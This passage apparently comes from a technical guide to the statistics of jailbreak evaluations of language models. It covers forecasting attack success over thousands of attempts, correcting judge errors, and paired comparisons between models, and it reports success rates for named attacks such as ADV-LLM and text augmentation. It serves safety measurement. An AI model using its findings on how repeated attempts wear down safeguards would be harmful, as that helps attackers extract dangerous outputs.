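3. Start from the observed any-success rate, pass@n, and shrink the unbroken share according to α.

The last step uses this formula, which they call the anchored estimator:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (1 − pass@n) × (n/k)^α

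Anchoring the forecast to the observed rate removes the constant C, and therefore much of the dependence on β. It also corrects part of the error if θ doesn't quite follow a Beta distribution. To get a 95% interval for the forecast, the evaluator computes the formula at both ends of the normal 95% interval for α.

Model A has an any-success rate of 20% with ten responses and a fitted α of about 0.064. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.8 × (10/1,000)^0.064, or 40%. The standard error of α is about 0.019, so the interval runs from 30% to 50%. For Model B, the fitted α is about 2.4 and the forecast is nearly 100%.

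### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench queries as Hughes and colleagues. They combined three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, and made 10,000 attempts per query for each of the 12 combinations. For each query, they picked 100 of those attempts at random, used them to forecast the success rate within 1,000 attempts, and compared the forecast with the rate in the full data.

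The plug-in shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, served as a comparison. It assumes that a query with no successes in the sample will never succeed, so it would forecast 20% for Model A and 60% for Model B at 1,000 attempts, the same as their rates at ten attempts.

Over the 12 combinations, the mean error was 1.66 percentage points for the anchored estimator and 12.04 for the plug-in. Four of the results were:

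| Attack, model and judge | Measured at 1,000 | Plug-in | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench classifier | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

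The low mean error partly reflects how often the attacks succeeded. In six of the 12 combinations, the measured rate was above 97%, so a forecast that was much too low would have been obviously wrong. In the other six, the anchored estimator was still more accurate, with a mean error of 2.5 points compared with 17.3 for the plug-in.

A forecast can also be close in percentage points but far off in relative terms on the share of queries where the attack fails. For ADV-LLM against Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the forecast success rate was 99.8% and the measured rate was 99.3%. The attack therefore failed on 0.7% of queries, more than three times the forecast 0.2%.

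These results support extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000 for attacks that succeed often, but they give much less support for extrapolating from ten. For individual attacks, Feng and colleagues report forecasts from ten attempts per query only up to 20 or 50 attempts, and those attacks had already succeeded on most queries by then.

They also did not test a model that resists nearly all attacks, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in the prompt injection tests described earlier. The lowest of the 12 measured rates was 72%. With very few successes, an evaluator could hardly estimate α.

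Testing more prompts makes the forecast more reliable. When Feng and colleagues used only 40 of the 159 queries, the mean error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In a simulation with 10,000 total responses, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

Tironi and colleagues found a similar pattern on reasoning benchmarks. They used five trials per task to forecast measures that cover 60 attempts. Their Beta mixtures had an average error of about 1 point on 3,600 science questions and 5 to 7 points on sets of 30 to 53 mathematics problems. The plug-in method was off by 13 to 15 points on every benchmark. The science questions also differed in difficulty, so the larger number of tasks may not fully explain the mixtures' smaller error on them.

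### What the interval leaves out

The interval for the anchored estimator reflects only the uncertainty in α. The formula treats the starting rate, pass@n, as exact, although Model A's 20% has a Wilson interval of 13% to 29%. It also assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution, including among the prompts that had no successes.

For Model A, that assumption matters more than the uncertainty in α. If θ is zero for all 80 prompts without a success, the rate at 1,000 attempts stays at 20%. If θ is 0.1% for each of them, the rate rises to 71%. The observed data are compatible with both, since 800 responses with θ = 0.1% would contain no success about 45% of the time. Both rates lie outside the interval of 30% to 50%.

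With n responses per prompt, an evaluation can't resolve success probabilities between 0 and 1/n, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. It can show how many prompts fall in that range, but not where in it each prompt lies. Sampling more responses narrows the range but doesn't remove the problem.

Feng and colleagues extend the model to include prompts that never succeed. If a share π of prompts has θ = 0 and the θ values of the rest follow a Beta distribution, pass@k levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. But the same limit on resolution makes π hard to estimate.

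They checked whether the Beta distribution fitted their data, and it passed in nine of the 12 combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. They attribute the poor fits partly to an excess of queries with observed rates near 0% or 100%, as in Model A. The forecasts in the two failed cases were within 2.3 points of the measured rates. The borderline case had the largest error, at 6.05 points.

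This kind of check mostly tests the part of the distribution that the evaluator can see. Two distributions can fit 100 responses per prompt equally well but differ in the share of prompts with a θ of one in 10,000.

Testing a forecast on simulated data that violates its assumed distribution of θ is informative only if the simulation changes the distribution's shape near zero. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests Beta-based forecasts for 1,000 attempts on simulated prompts whose θ follows a Kumaraswamy distribution, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this distribution also produces a power law. Tironi and colleagues' mixtures have the same limitation. They allow more varied shapes in the middle of the range, but each component still follows a power law near zero.

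An evaluator can partly test the method by holding out some of the data. With 100 responses per prompt, for example, the evaluator can fit the distribution to ten per prompt, forecast pass@100 and compare the forecast with the observed rate. A large error would be a reason not to extrapolate to 1,000, but even a reassuringly small one wouldn't test the assumption about prompts that need thousands of attempts.

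### The trap model's challenge to a fixed exponent

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a power law with a fixed exponent. Biroli borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a system has to cross a barrier to leave a stable state. By analogy, a harmful response requires crossing a barrier whose height depends on the prompt, and θ shrinks exponentially as the barrier gets higher.

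If barrier heights follow a bell curve across prompts, then so does the logarithm of θ, which means θ has a log-normal distribution. Extremely small values of θ are rarer under this distribution than under any Beta distribution. Resistant prompts therefore run out sooner, and the exponent keeps rising as the number of attempts grows.

Biroli made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 prompts from AdvBench with two Qwen2.5 models, and measured the exponent at different points along the curve. For the 7-billion-parameter model, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. Making ten times as many attempts would reduce the share of prompts still unbroken by about a quarter at the lower exponent and by more than three quarters at the higher one.

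A Beta distribution also predicts that the exponent rises at first but then levels off at α. Biroli found no such plateau. A gradual rise would explain why earlier forecasts were often too low. Nine of the 12 forecasts by Feng and colleagues were below the measured rate, and they identify this tendency as a problem to investigate.

To compare the methods, Biroli fitted each one to data from at most 100 variations of each prompt and forecast the unbroken share for up to 10,000. Across two models and three ways of labeling the responses, the typical errors were:

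| Method | Typical error in the unbroken share |
|---|---|
| Log-normal (trap model) | a factor of 1.04 to 1.23 |
| Beta distribution | a factor of 1.25 to 1.94 |
| Power law | a factor of 1.4 to 20 |

The log-normal forecasts were also more accurate when Biroli fitted the distribution to half of the prompts and predicted the results for the other half.

This is good evidence against a fixed exponent for these two language models, but it doesn't show that the trap model forecasts better from a small sample. Biroli fitted the trap model to 30,000 responses per prompt (300 for each of 100 variations), while Feng and colleagues used 100 responses per prompt. Both language models are also small, and most of the attacks required access to a model's internals, which outside attackers on a commercial service don't have.

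The difference may also be too small to matter at 1,000 attempts. For the 3-billion-parameter model, with a more lenient judge, the Beta and log-normal forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only after the unbroken share had fallen below 0.1%. For the larger model, they diverged within a few hundred attempts.

### How a limited set of prompts bends the curve

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report another departure from the power law. Under strong attacks on weaker models, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially:

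unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

They explain this by a minimum chance of success. If the attack has some chance of working on even the safest prompt, it soon succeeds on every prompt once the number of attempts passes a certain point. The constant μ measures that minimum and is zero when some prompts are almost perfectly safe. In their experiments, the curve bent this way for Llama-3.2-3B but stayed close to a power law for a stronger OpenAI model.

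Biroli argues that a limited number of prompts can produce the same bend. The unbroken share for M prompts is the average of M exponential curves. Once the attack has succeeded on all the easier prompts, only the hardest prompt's curve is left, and it falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 prompts, the bend appeared after more attempts in larger subsets. If all prompts shared a minimum, the bend would instead stay in about the same place once the set was large enough.

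The bend toward exponential decline is real if the claim is about exactly these prompts, because the attacker will eventually succeed on the hardest one. It is misleading as evidence about a wider population, since a larger sample would contain harder prompts.

The judge can also create a minimum chance of success by mislabeling safe responses as harmful. With the lenient judge, the curve for the smaller Qwen model bent at about 100 attempts. But for the 20 hardest prompts, a human check found real harm in only 2 of 97 responses that this judge had flagged and the HarmBench classifier had not. With the HarmBench classifier, the bend in Biroli's fitted model comes at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the 10,000 in the experiment.

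### What would decide between the explanations

The competing accounts make different predictions about larger experiments:

| Assumption about θ | Exponent as attempts increase | Effect of adding more prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | Levels off at α | The power law continues for more attempts |
| Log-normal distribution | Keeps rising slowly | Any exponential bend moves to more attempts |
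| Same minimum above zero for all prompts | Rises in proportion to attempts | The bend stays in place |
| Some prompts have θ = 0 | Falls toward zero | The success rate still levels off below 100% |

A decisive experiment would need many attempts on many more prompts. With 159 prompts, each prompt is 0.6% of the set, so the curve can't distinguish the explanations once the share of unbroken prompts is that low. Running 4,000 independent prompts 10,000 times each would extend the usable range, but would take 40 million responses per model, ten times as many as Biroli's long run.

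People would also have to check the apparent successes on the hardest prompts, because a few judge errors there could change the exponent. The experiment would also have to include a current, well-defended model, since the accounts differ most when many prompts have had no success.

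## How judge errors build up over repeated samples

Judge errors distort every rate calculated from repeated responses, not only forecasts for thousands of attempts. Two rates describe these errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it marks as harmful.

The same errors affect some measures much more than others. Suppose the counts for Models A and B were the true numbers of harmful responses, and a judge caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the safe responses at random. The expected results would be:

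| Measure | Model A, true | Model A, reported | Model B, true | Model B, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 10.0% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| Pass@5 | 17.8% | 21.8% | 38.3% | 41.4% |
| Any-success rate | 20.0% | 27.6% | 60.0% | 63.8% |
| Prompts with more than half successes | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

One false positive changes the average rate by only one response, but it can make a whole prompt count as a success in the any-success rate. Model A's any-success rate rises more than Model B's because A has twice as many prompts without a harmful response.

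### Correcting the average rate

The judge's successes consist of the harmful responses it catches and the safe responses it flags by mistake:

expected reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Subtracting FPR from both sides leaves (TPR − FPR) × true rate on the right, so:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% reports 10% for both Model A and Model B, the corrected rate for each is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. This judge's reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 33%, because there are then so many safe responses that false positives outnumber missed harmful responses.

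Other judges err mainly in the opposite direction. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 responses. The people considered about 45% of the responses harmful. The precision, recall and accuracy that Gao reports imply these error rates:

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
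| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do better.

Gao suggests correcting the classifier's reported rate by multiplying it by the classifier's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't add back missed harmful responses. Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. The classifier's precision was 83.5% on Gao's data, but with the same error rates it would be 24% if 5% of responses were harmful.

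### Adding the judge's uncertainty to the interval

An evaluator has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a limited number of hand-labeled responses. If the estimated FPR is 2 points too low, the corrected rate will be too high however many responses the model gives. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty in both error rates:

variance = [variance of reported rate + (1 − true rate)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + (true rate)² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

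Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labeled responses that are truly safe and truly harmful. Lee and colleagues assume the test responses are independent, so with repeated sampling the first term should be the clustered variance instead.

With 200 safe and 100 harmful responses labeled by hand, the standard error of the corrected rate is 3.3 percentage points for Model A and 2.2 for Model B. Treating the judge's error rates as exact would give 2.8 and 1.3. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would stay at about 1.7 points unless people labeled more responses.

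Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, using 1,000 test responses and 200 hand labels. The uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all values.

The correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close. If they differ by only 20 points, dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the reported rate by five. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a difference of 9 points when Mistral Large judged one model's answers to biology questions, and the interval included zero, so the judge's verdicts provided almost no information about the true rate.

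*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, using a judge that flags too much. It cautiously reports two main results: the violations that software can verify, and an uncorrected estimate that adds the judge's verdicts. It gives the corrected estimate separately to show how much the result depends on the judge.

### False positives over many responses

If a judge's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n safe responses is 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ, where FPR is its false positive rate. With an FPR of 1%, the judge would mark about 10% of safe prompts as successes over 10 responses and 63% over 100. If Model A never responded unsafely to its 80 prompts without a success, drawing 100 responses per prompt would still raise its any-success rate from 20% to about 71%.

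Errors are not independent if something about a prompt repeatedly misleads the judge. For example, a judge might flag every safe answer that discusses a weapon's history. Such errors fall on fewer prompts than independent errors would, so they inflate the any-success rate less. The table shows the share of perfectly safe prompts marked as successes when the FPR averages 1%. The middle row assumes that the chance of a false positive follows a Beta distribution across prompts.

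| How judge errors fall | 10 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Intra-cluster correlation of 0.1 | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| Always on the same prompts | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Repeated errors are harder to correct because the average false positive rate alone no longer determines how much they inflate the results. An evaluator would also need to know how that rate varies across prompts, which requires hand-labeling many responses per prompt.

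Real judges seem to repeat their errors. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels and found that judges' accuracy varied considerably across harmful requests. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Adding more judges may therefore not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided only as much information as about two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

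Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show how hard it can be to tell judge errors from rare failures. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts, with five responses per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The average success rate was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one success rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no success in the short run, 790 had one in the long run. Independent false positives in 0.12% of responses would be enough to produce that many.

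Random judge errors alone are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers could partly predict which prompts would eventually have a success. Among the tenth of these prompts that their model ranked as riskiest, 41% had a success, compared with 16% overall. But a judge that repeatedly misjudges responses on certain topics could also produce a predictable pattern.

Their check of the judge can't settle the question. One of the researchers labeled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the results imply a false positive rate (FPR) of about 16%. That rate can't apply to the whole run, because the judge flagged fewer than 8% of all responses and the correction formula would give a negative rate. The 200 responses were evidently not typical of the run.

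Even a very accurate judge leaves considerable uncertainty over many attempts. Suppose people check 2,000 safe responses and find that the judge wrongly flagged one, a rate of 0.05% with a Wilson interval of 0.01% to 0.28%. If errors are independent, a judge with a 0.05% error rate would mark 4.9% of prompts as successes over 100 attempts, even if every response was safe. Across the interval, that figure ranges from about 1% to 25%.

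### One hundred responses to the same request

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the judge can matter when a single success is enough. They sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used.

| Judge | What counts as a success | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase check | No phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
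| Fine-tuned classifier | A risk score above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with a written rubric | No refusal, and a combined score above 0.5 for being specific and convincing | 50% |
| Informal manual review | One researcher's own judgment | About 42% |

The refusal-phrase check reached 100% partly because it accepts any text without a listed phrase, including incoherent text that contains words from the request.

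The 50% figure is more credible, but Nguyen and colleagues had not validated the Qwen3 judge for this use. If the judge wrongly flagged each response with an independent probability of 0.7%, it would produce 50% over 100 responses even if the model never gave a harmful one. The manual review makes that explanation unlikely because its results largely matched the judge's on which requests had succeeded, but the review was too informal for 42% to be a reliable correction.

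The study also does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the whole experiment, or whether other models behave the same way. To find out how many of the successes were real, at least two people would need to label the flagged responses independently, using written criteria.

In the same paper, the judges disagreed even more about an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the refusal-phrase check counted 144 successes and the Qwen3 judge counted 4. For one model, 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, but the refusal-phrase check clearly misclassified these responses as successes.

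### When the judge errs differently on two systems

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of responses correctly for both, yet the expected reported rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, which gives a measured rate of 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%. They imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% for the second, which gives 60%. Sampling more prompts or responses would only make the false 14-point difference look more certain.

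The correction formula gives 50% for both systems when each system's own error rates are used. Using their average error rates for both would give 38% and 62%, which widens the false gap to 23 points. Fiedler found a similar problem in real data on biology questions, where using one set of error rates to compare two models led to high confidence in the wrong one.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and, where relevant, each jailbreak method.

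### What to check by hand

People should label a separate sample of each model's responses from the evaluation itself, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Since harmful responses are often rare, it helps to sample flagged and unflagged responses separately. Suppose the judge flags 100 of Model A's 1,000 responses. People read all 100 and confirm that 60 are harmful, then find 2 harmful responses in a random sample of 200 from the 900 unflagged ones. The estimated total is 60 + 900 × 2/200 = 69 harmful responses, or an average rate of 6.9%. This calculation doesn't need separate estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR.

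If several labeled responses come from the same prompt, the intervals for the judge's error rates also need to account for clustering. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting both error rates with intervals clustered by question.

For the any-success rate, prompts with a single success deserve the most attention, because one judge error can decide the result. For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), two people graded 400 responses that a judge had flagged as harmful. When only one of a prompt's responses was flagged, it was actually harmful 54% of the time. If that figure applied to Model B's 40 prompts with one success, about 18 of them would no longer count as successes, and the any-success rate would fall from 60% to about 42%. Model A has no prompts with exactly one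 success.

Beyer and colleagues argue that false positives have little effect when most successful prompts have several flagged responses. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, their correction lowered the any-success rate over 50 responses only from 65% to 62%. But the size of the correction is uncertain. When they drew one response per prompt, they found that 59% of flagged responses were truly harmful, which implies that the one-response rates should fall by about two fifths, yet their corrected rates fall by only about a fifth. Several flagged responses to a prompt are also weaker evidence of a real success if the judge tends to repeat the same mistake.

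Schwinn and colleagues likewise recommend collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first. A person can then read them until one proves harmful, which confirms the prompt as a success. This takes far less work than estimating a very low FPR. An evaluator would need nearly 6,000 hand-labeled safe responses with no judge errors to show that independent false positives affect fewer than 5% of safe prompts over 100 responses.

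An evaluator who reads only flagged responses won't find the harmful ones that the judge missed. The evaluator should therefore also read a random sample of responses from prompts with no successes, especially if the judge has a low TPR.

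## Comparing models on the same prompts

Even if a judge errs at the same rates on two models, chance could still explain the gap between their scores. Suppose a developer retrains Model A to improve its responses to the prompts where it did worst, then tests the new version, Model C, on the same 100 prompts, sampling ten responses per prompt.

| Prompts | Successes out of 10, Model A | Successes out of 10, Model C |
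|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Average rate | 10% | 7% |

To judge the drop of 3 percentage points, the evaluator divides it by its standard error, which gives the z-score. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time, and by convention such a result counts as statistically significant. The z-score depends heavily on how the evaluator calculates the standard error:

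| Calculation | Standard error of the difference | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| All responses independent | 1.25 points | 2.4 |
| Clustered by prompt, models unpaired | 2.88 points | 1.0 |
| Clustered by prompt, models paired | 0.90 points | 3.3 |

The unpaired calculations combine the two models' standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_C²). With clustering, the standard errors are 2.42 points for Model A and 1.56 for Model C. The paired calculation uses the difference between the models on each prompt, which is 30 points for ten prompts and zero for the other 90. These 100 differences have a standard deviation of 9.0 points, and dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.90 points.

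Correcting only for clustering makes the drop look like noise, with a 95% interval of −2.6 to 8.6 points. Also pairing the models by prompt narrows the interval to 1.2 to 4.8 points, which is stronger evidence of a drop than the naive calculation gave.

### Why shared weak prompts cancel out

Most of the uncertainty in Model A's average comes from which prompts the evaluator happened to pick. If the sample had contained 13 of the worst prompts instead of 10, and three fewer safe ones, Model A's rate would have been 2.4 points higher and Model C's 1.5 points higher, so the difference between them would have changed by only 0.9 points.

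Miller expresses this with the covariance, which measures how far two models' results rise and fall together across prompts:

variance of the difference = (variance of A's shares + variance of C's shares − 2 × covariance) / M

For Models A and C, this is (0.05859 + 0.02434 − 0.07475) / 100, and its square root is again 0.90 points. Only the θ values contribute to the covariance on average, because the randomness in one model's responses is independent of the randomness in the other's. Model A's first response to a prompt is no more related to Model C's first response than to its second, so the evaluator should pair the models by prompt and not by response.

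Models A and C have a correlation of 0.99 between their shares because one is a modified version of the other. Pairing usually reduces the standard error by less than it does here. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on 100 shared questions, and its paired standard errors ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones. If two models tended to fail on different prompts, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, but the paired calculation would still be the right one.

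Pairing requires results for each prompt, which many reports don't publish. Miller suggests that reports comparing models include the paired standard error and the correlation. A reader can calculate the paired standard error from the correlation and each model's standard error, as √(SE_A² + SE_C² − 2 × SE_A × SE_C × correlation).

A paired comparison also needs clustering when prompts come in groups. Suppose, as before, that the 100 prompts are 20 harmful requests in five templates each, and that the ten improved prompts come from just two requests. The evaluator then calculates one difference per request: 30 points for two requests and zero for the other 18. The standard error rises to 2.1 points and the z-score falls to 1.5, so the evidence that retraining helped with this kind of request is weak.

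### Checking the result with a sign test

The z-score assumes that the average difference would follow a bell curve in repeated evaluations. That is doubtful here, because 90 of the 100 differences are zero. The sign test avoids this assumption by counting only how many prompts got better and how many got worse. If retraining had made no difference, each prompt whose count changed would be equally likely to move in either direction. The chance of all ten moving the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.

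The sign test ignores the size of each change, so it can be misleading when there are many small improvements and one large deterioration. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, includes a test that takes size into account. This test repeatedly flips the sign of each prompt's difference at random and records how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. For Models A and C, the two tests give the same p-value because all ten changes are the same size.

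With the 20 requests grouped into five templates, only two independent units changed. Both improved, so the sign test gives a p-value of 0.5, the probability that two coin flips match.

### When the aggregation removes the difference

Model C's any-success rate is 20%, the same as Model A's. No prompt went from having a success to having none, so no test could show a difference. Retraining helped people who send each request once, but had no measurable effect against an attacker who makes ten attempts.

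The gap shrinks quickly as the number of attempts grows, from 3.0 points at k = 1 to 2.0 at k = 2, 0.8 at k = 3 and 0.04 at k = 5. The paired z-score stays at 3.3 through k = 5 because the ten prompts all change by the same amount and the standard error shrinks in proportion. A gap of 0.04 points can thus be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Wang makes a similar point about averages. With enough responses, even a tiny but consistent difference becomes significant, so evaluators also need a standard for how large a difference matters.

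For the any-success rate, each prompt gives one yes or no per model, and only prompts on which the models disagree provide evidence of a difference. If b prompts succeed only against the first model and c only against the second, the standard error of the difference is:

√((b + c) − (b − c)²/M) / M

The standard error of the 40-point gap between Model A's any-success rate of 20% and Model B's 60% depends on which prompts succeeded against each model. If all 20 of A's successful prompts also succeeded against B, it is 4.9 points. If none did, it is 8.0 points, and the interval for the gap is still 24 to 56 points. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation for the gap, whichever prompts succeeded. Evaluators can test such data for significance with McNemar's test, whose exact form is a sign test on the prompts where the two models' results differ.

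### How much noise comes from responses and from questions

Wang used millions of results on individual questions to measure how much of the noise in comparisons between many pairs of models comes from randomness in the responses ("prediction noise") and how much comes from the choice of questions ("data noise"). Pairing the models' results by question mainly reduces data noise.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates what these steps achieve together for typical models that solve about half the problems:

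| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many responses | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one response per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many responses | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

When models were paired, prediction noise, which comes from sampling responses, was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Wang had about 1,000 responses to each of the 500 mathematics questions in MATH500. On that set, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the responses.

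The imbalance was greater between two versions of one model that started from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training). On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was about one sixth of the standard error from the responses. The paired z-score was 1.7 with one response per question and rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints.

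Extra responses per prompt can therefore help much more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's rate. If the observed shares for Models A and C were their true probabilities, going from one response per prompt to ten would cut the standard error of the difference by more than half, from 2.8 to 1.2 points, but would cut Model A's own standard error by only about a fifth.

Wang's results also support Miller's advice not to lower the temperature to reduce noise. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what a program does, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. The total was about the same at both temperatures, but more of it could be reduced at 0.8 by averaging over several responses per prompt.

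Correcting the between-prompt variance for a small number of responses matters most in paired comparisons. With five responses per question on MATH500, omitting the correction caused a 70% error in the estimated variance, even when Wang simulated a benchmark of 2,000 questions.

All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and the analysis does not correct for related questions. Safety evaluations may have a different balance between prediction noise and noise from the choice of prompts. Two models from different developers could fail on different prompts, which would leave more noise from the choice of prompts after pairing. If a model's responses to a prompt nearly always get the same verdict, there would be little prediction noise to remove.

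### Should overlapping intervals mean no winner?

Hariri and colleagues recommend declaring no winner when two models' intervals overlap. The rule is easy to apply to a published chart, and it prevents people from overinterpreting tiny gaps. But it can miss real differences. For example, the wider-population intervals for Models A and C, 5.3% to 14.7% and 3.9% to 10.1%, overlap heavily even though the paired z-score is 3.3.

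Requiring two models' 95% confidence intervals not to overlap before calling the models different is too strict, even for independent results. Two intervals with the same standard error, s, stop overlapping when the estimates are 2 × 1.96 × s apart. The standard test requires a gap of only 1.96 × √2 × s, because chance errors in the two estimates are unlikely to be both large and in opposite directions. The overlap rule requires a gap about 41% larger. If two models are equally good, an analyst using the rule would wrongly pick a winner about 0.6% of the time, compared with 5% for the test. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, conclude that analysts shouldn't use overlap for formal testing unless they know its deficiencies and lack the information for a better method.

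*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives an example of two overlapping intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, where the p-value for the difference is 0.03. The guide adds that a difference is not significant if one result's interval contains the other's estimate. This rule holds for independent results but can fail for paired ones. Models A and C meet its condition, since each model's interval contains the other's estimate (10% for A and 7% for C).

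If two models' correctly calculated 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant whether or not the results are paired, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors. This doesn't hold for intervals that ignore clustering, which can be so narrow that they fail to overlap by chance.

Hariri and colleagues' intervals treat the questions as fixed, so pairing makes no difference. Only the responses vary by chance, and the two models' responses are independent. The fixed-prompt intervals for Models A and C are 8.8% to 11.2% and 5.7% to 8.3%, which do not overlap, so the overlap rule separates the models. But the uniform priors that Hariri and colleagues use by default change the intervals to 15.0% to 18.4% and 12.4% to 15.9%, which overlap. The paper's z-test ranks one model above another when z exceeds 1.645. With the uniform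 priors, z is 2.0 for these two models, so the test separates them but the overlap rule does not. The test's threshold is also lenient, since it would separate two equal models about 10% of the time.

Showing narrower intervals on a chart can avoid some of the problem. In *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study of wildlife statistics, MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013) found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap gives about the same answer as a test at the 5% level. This works for independent estimates with similar standard errors, but not for models tested on the same prompts. For those, the evaluator should report an interval for the difference between the models.

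### Rankings that reverse with more attempts

Two jailbreak methods that Feng and colleagues tested on GPT-4.1-mini changed places as the number of attempts grew. ADV-LLM, which uses a trained model to write additions to the prompt, had the higher success rate on a single attempt. Text augmentation, which randomly alters letters in the prompt, had overtaken it by 15 attempts, according to the HarmBench classifier. The gap then became large:

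| Attempts per request | ADV-LLM | Text augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 92.6% |

With 159 requests, the unpaired standard error of the gap at 200 attempts is about 5 points, so the 16-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The crossing point is much less certain, because the gap around it is close to zero. A paired interval for the gap at each number of attempts would show where the data can't distinguish the two methods.

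Rankings reverse because the average rate and the success rate over many attempts depend on different parts of the distribution of θ. In an example from Wang, one model has a 10% chance of success on every question, while another always succeeds on half of the questions and never on the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% compared with 10%, but the first overtakes it at the seventh attempt and eventually succeeds on every question. If success means a harmful response, the first model looks safer on a single attempt but is more vulnerable over seven or more.

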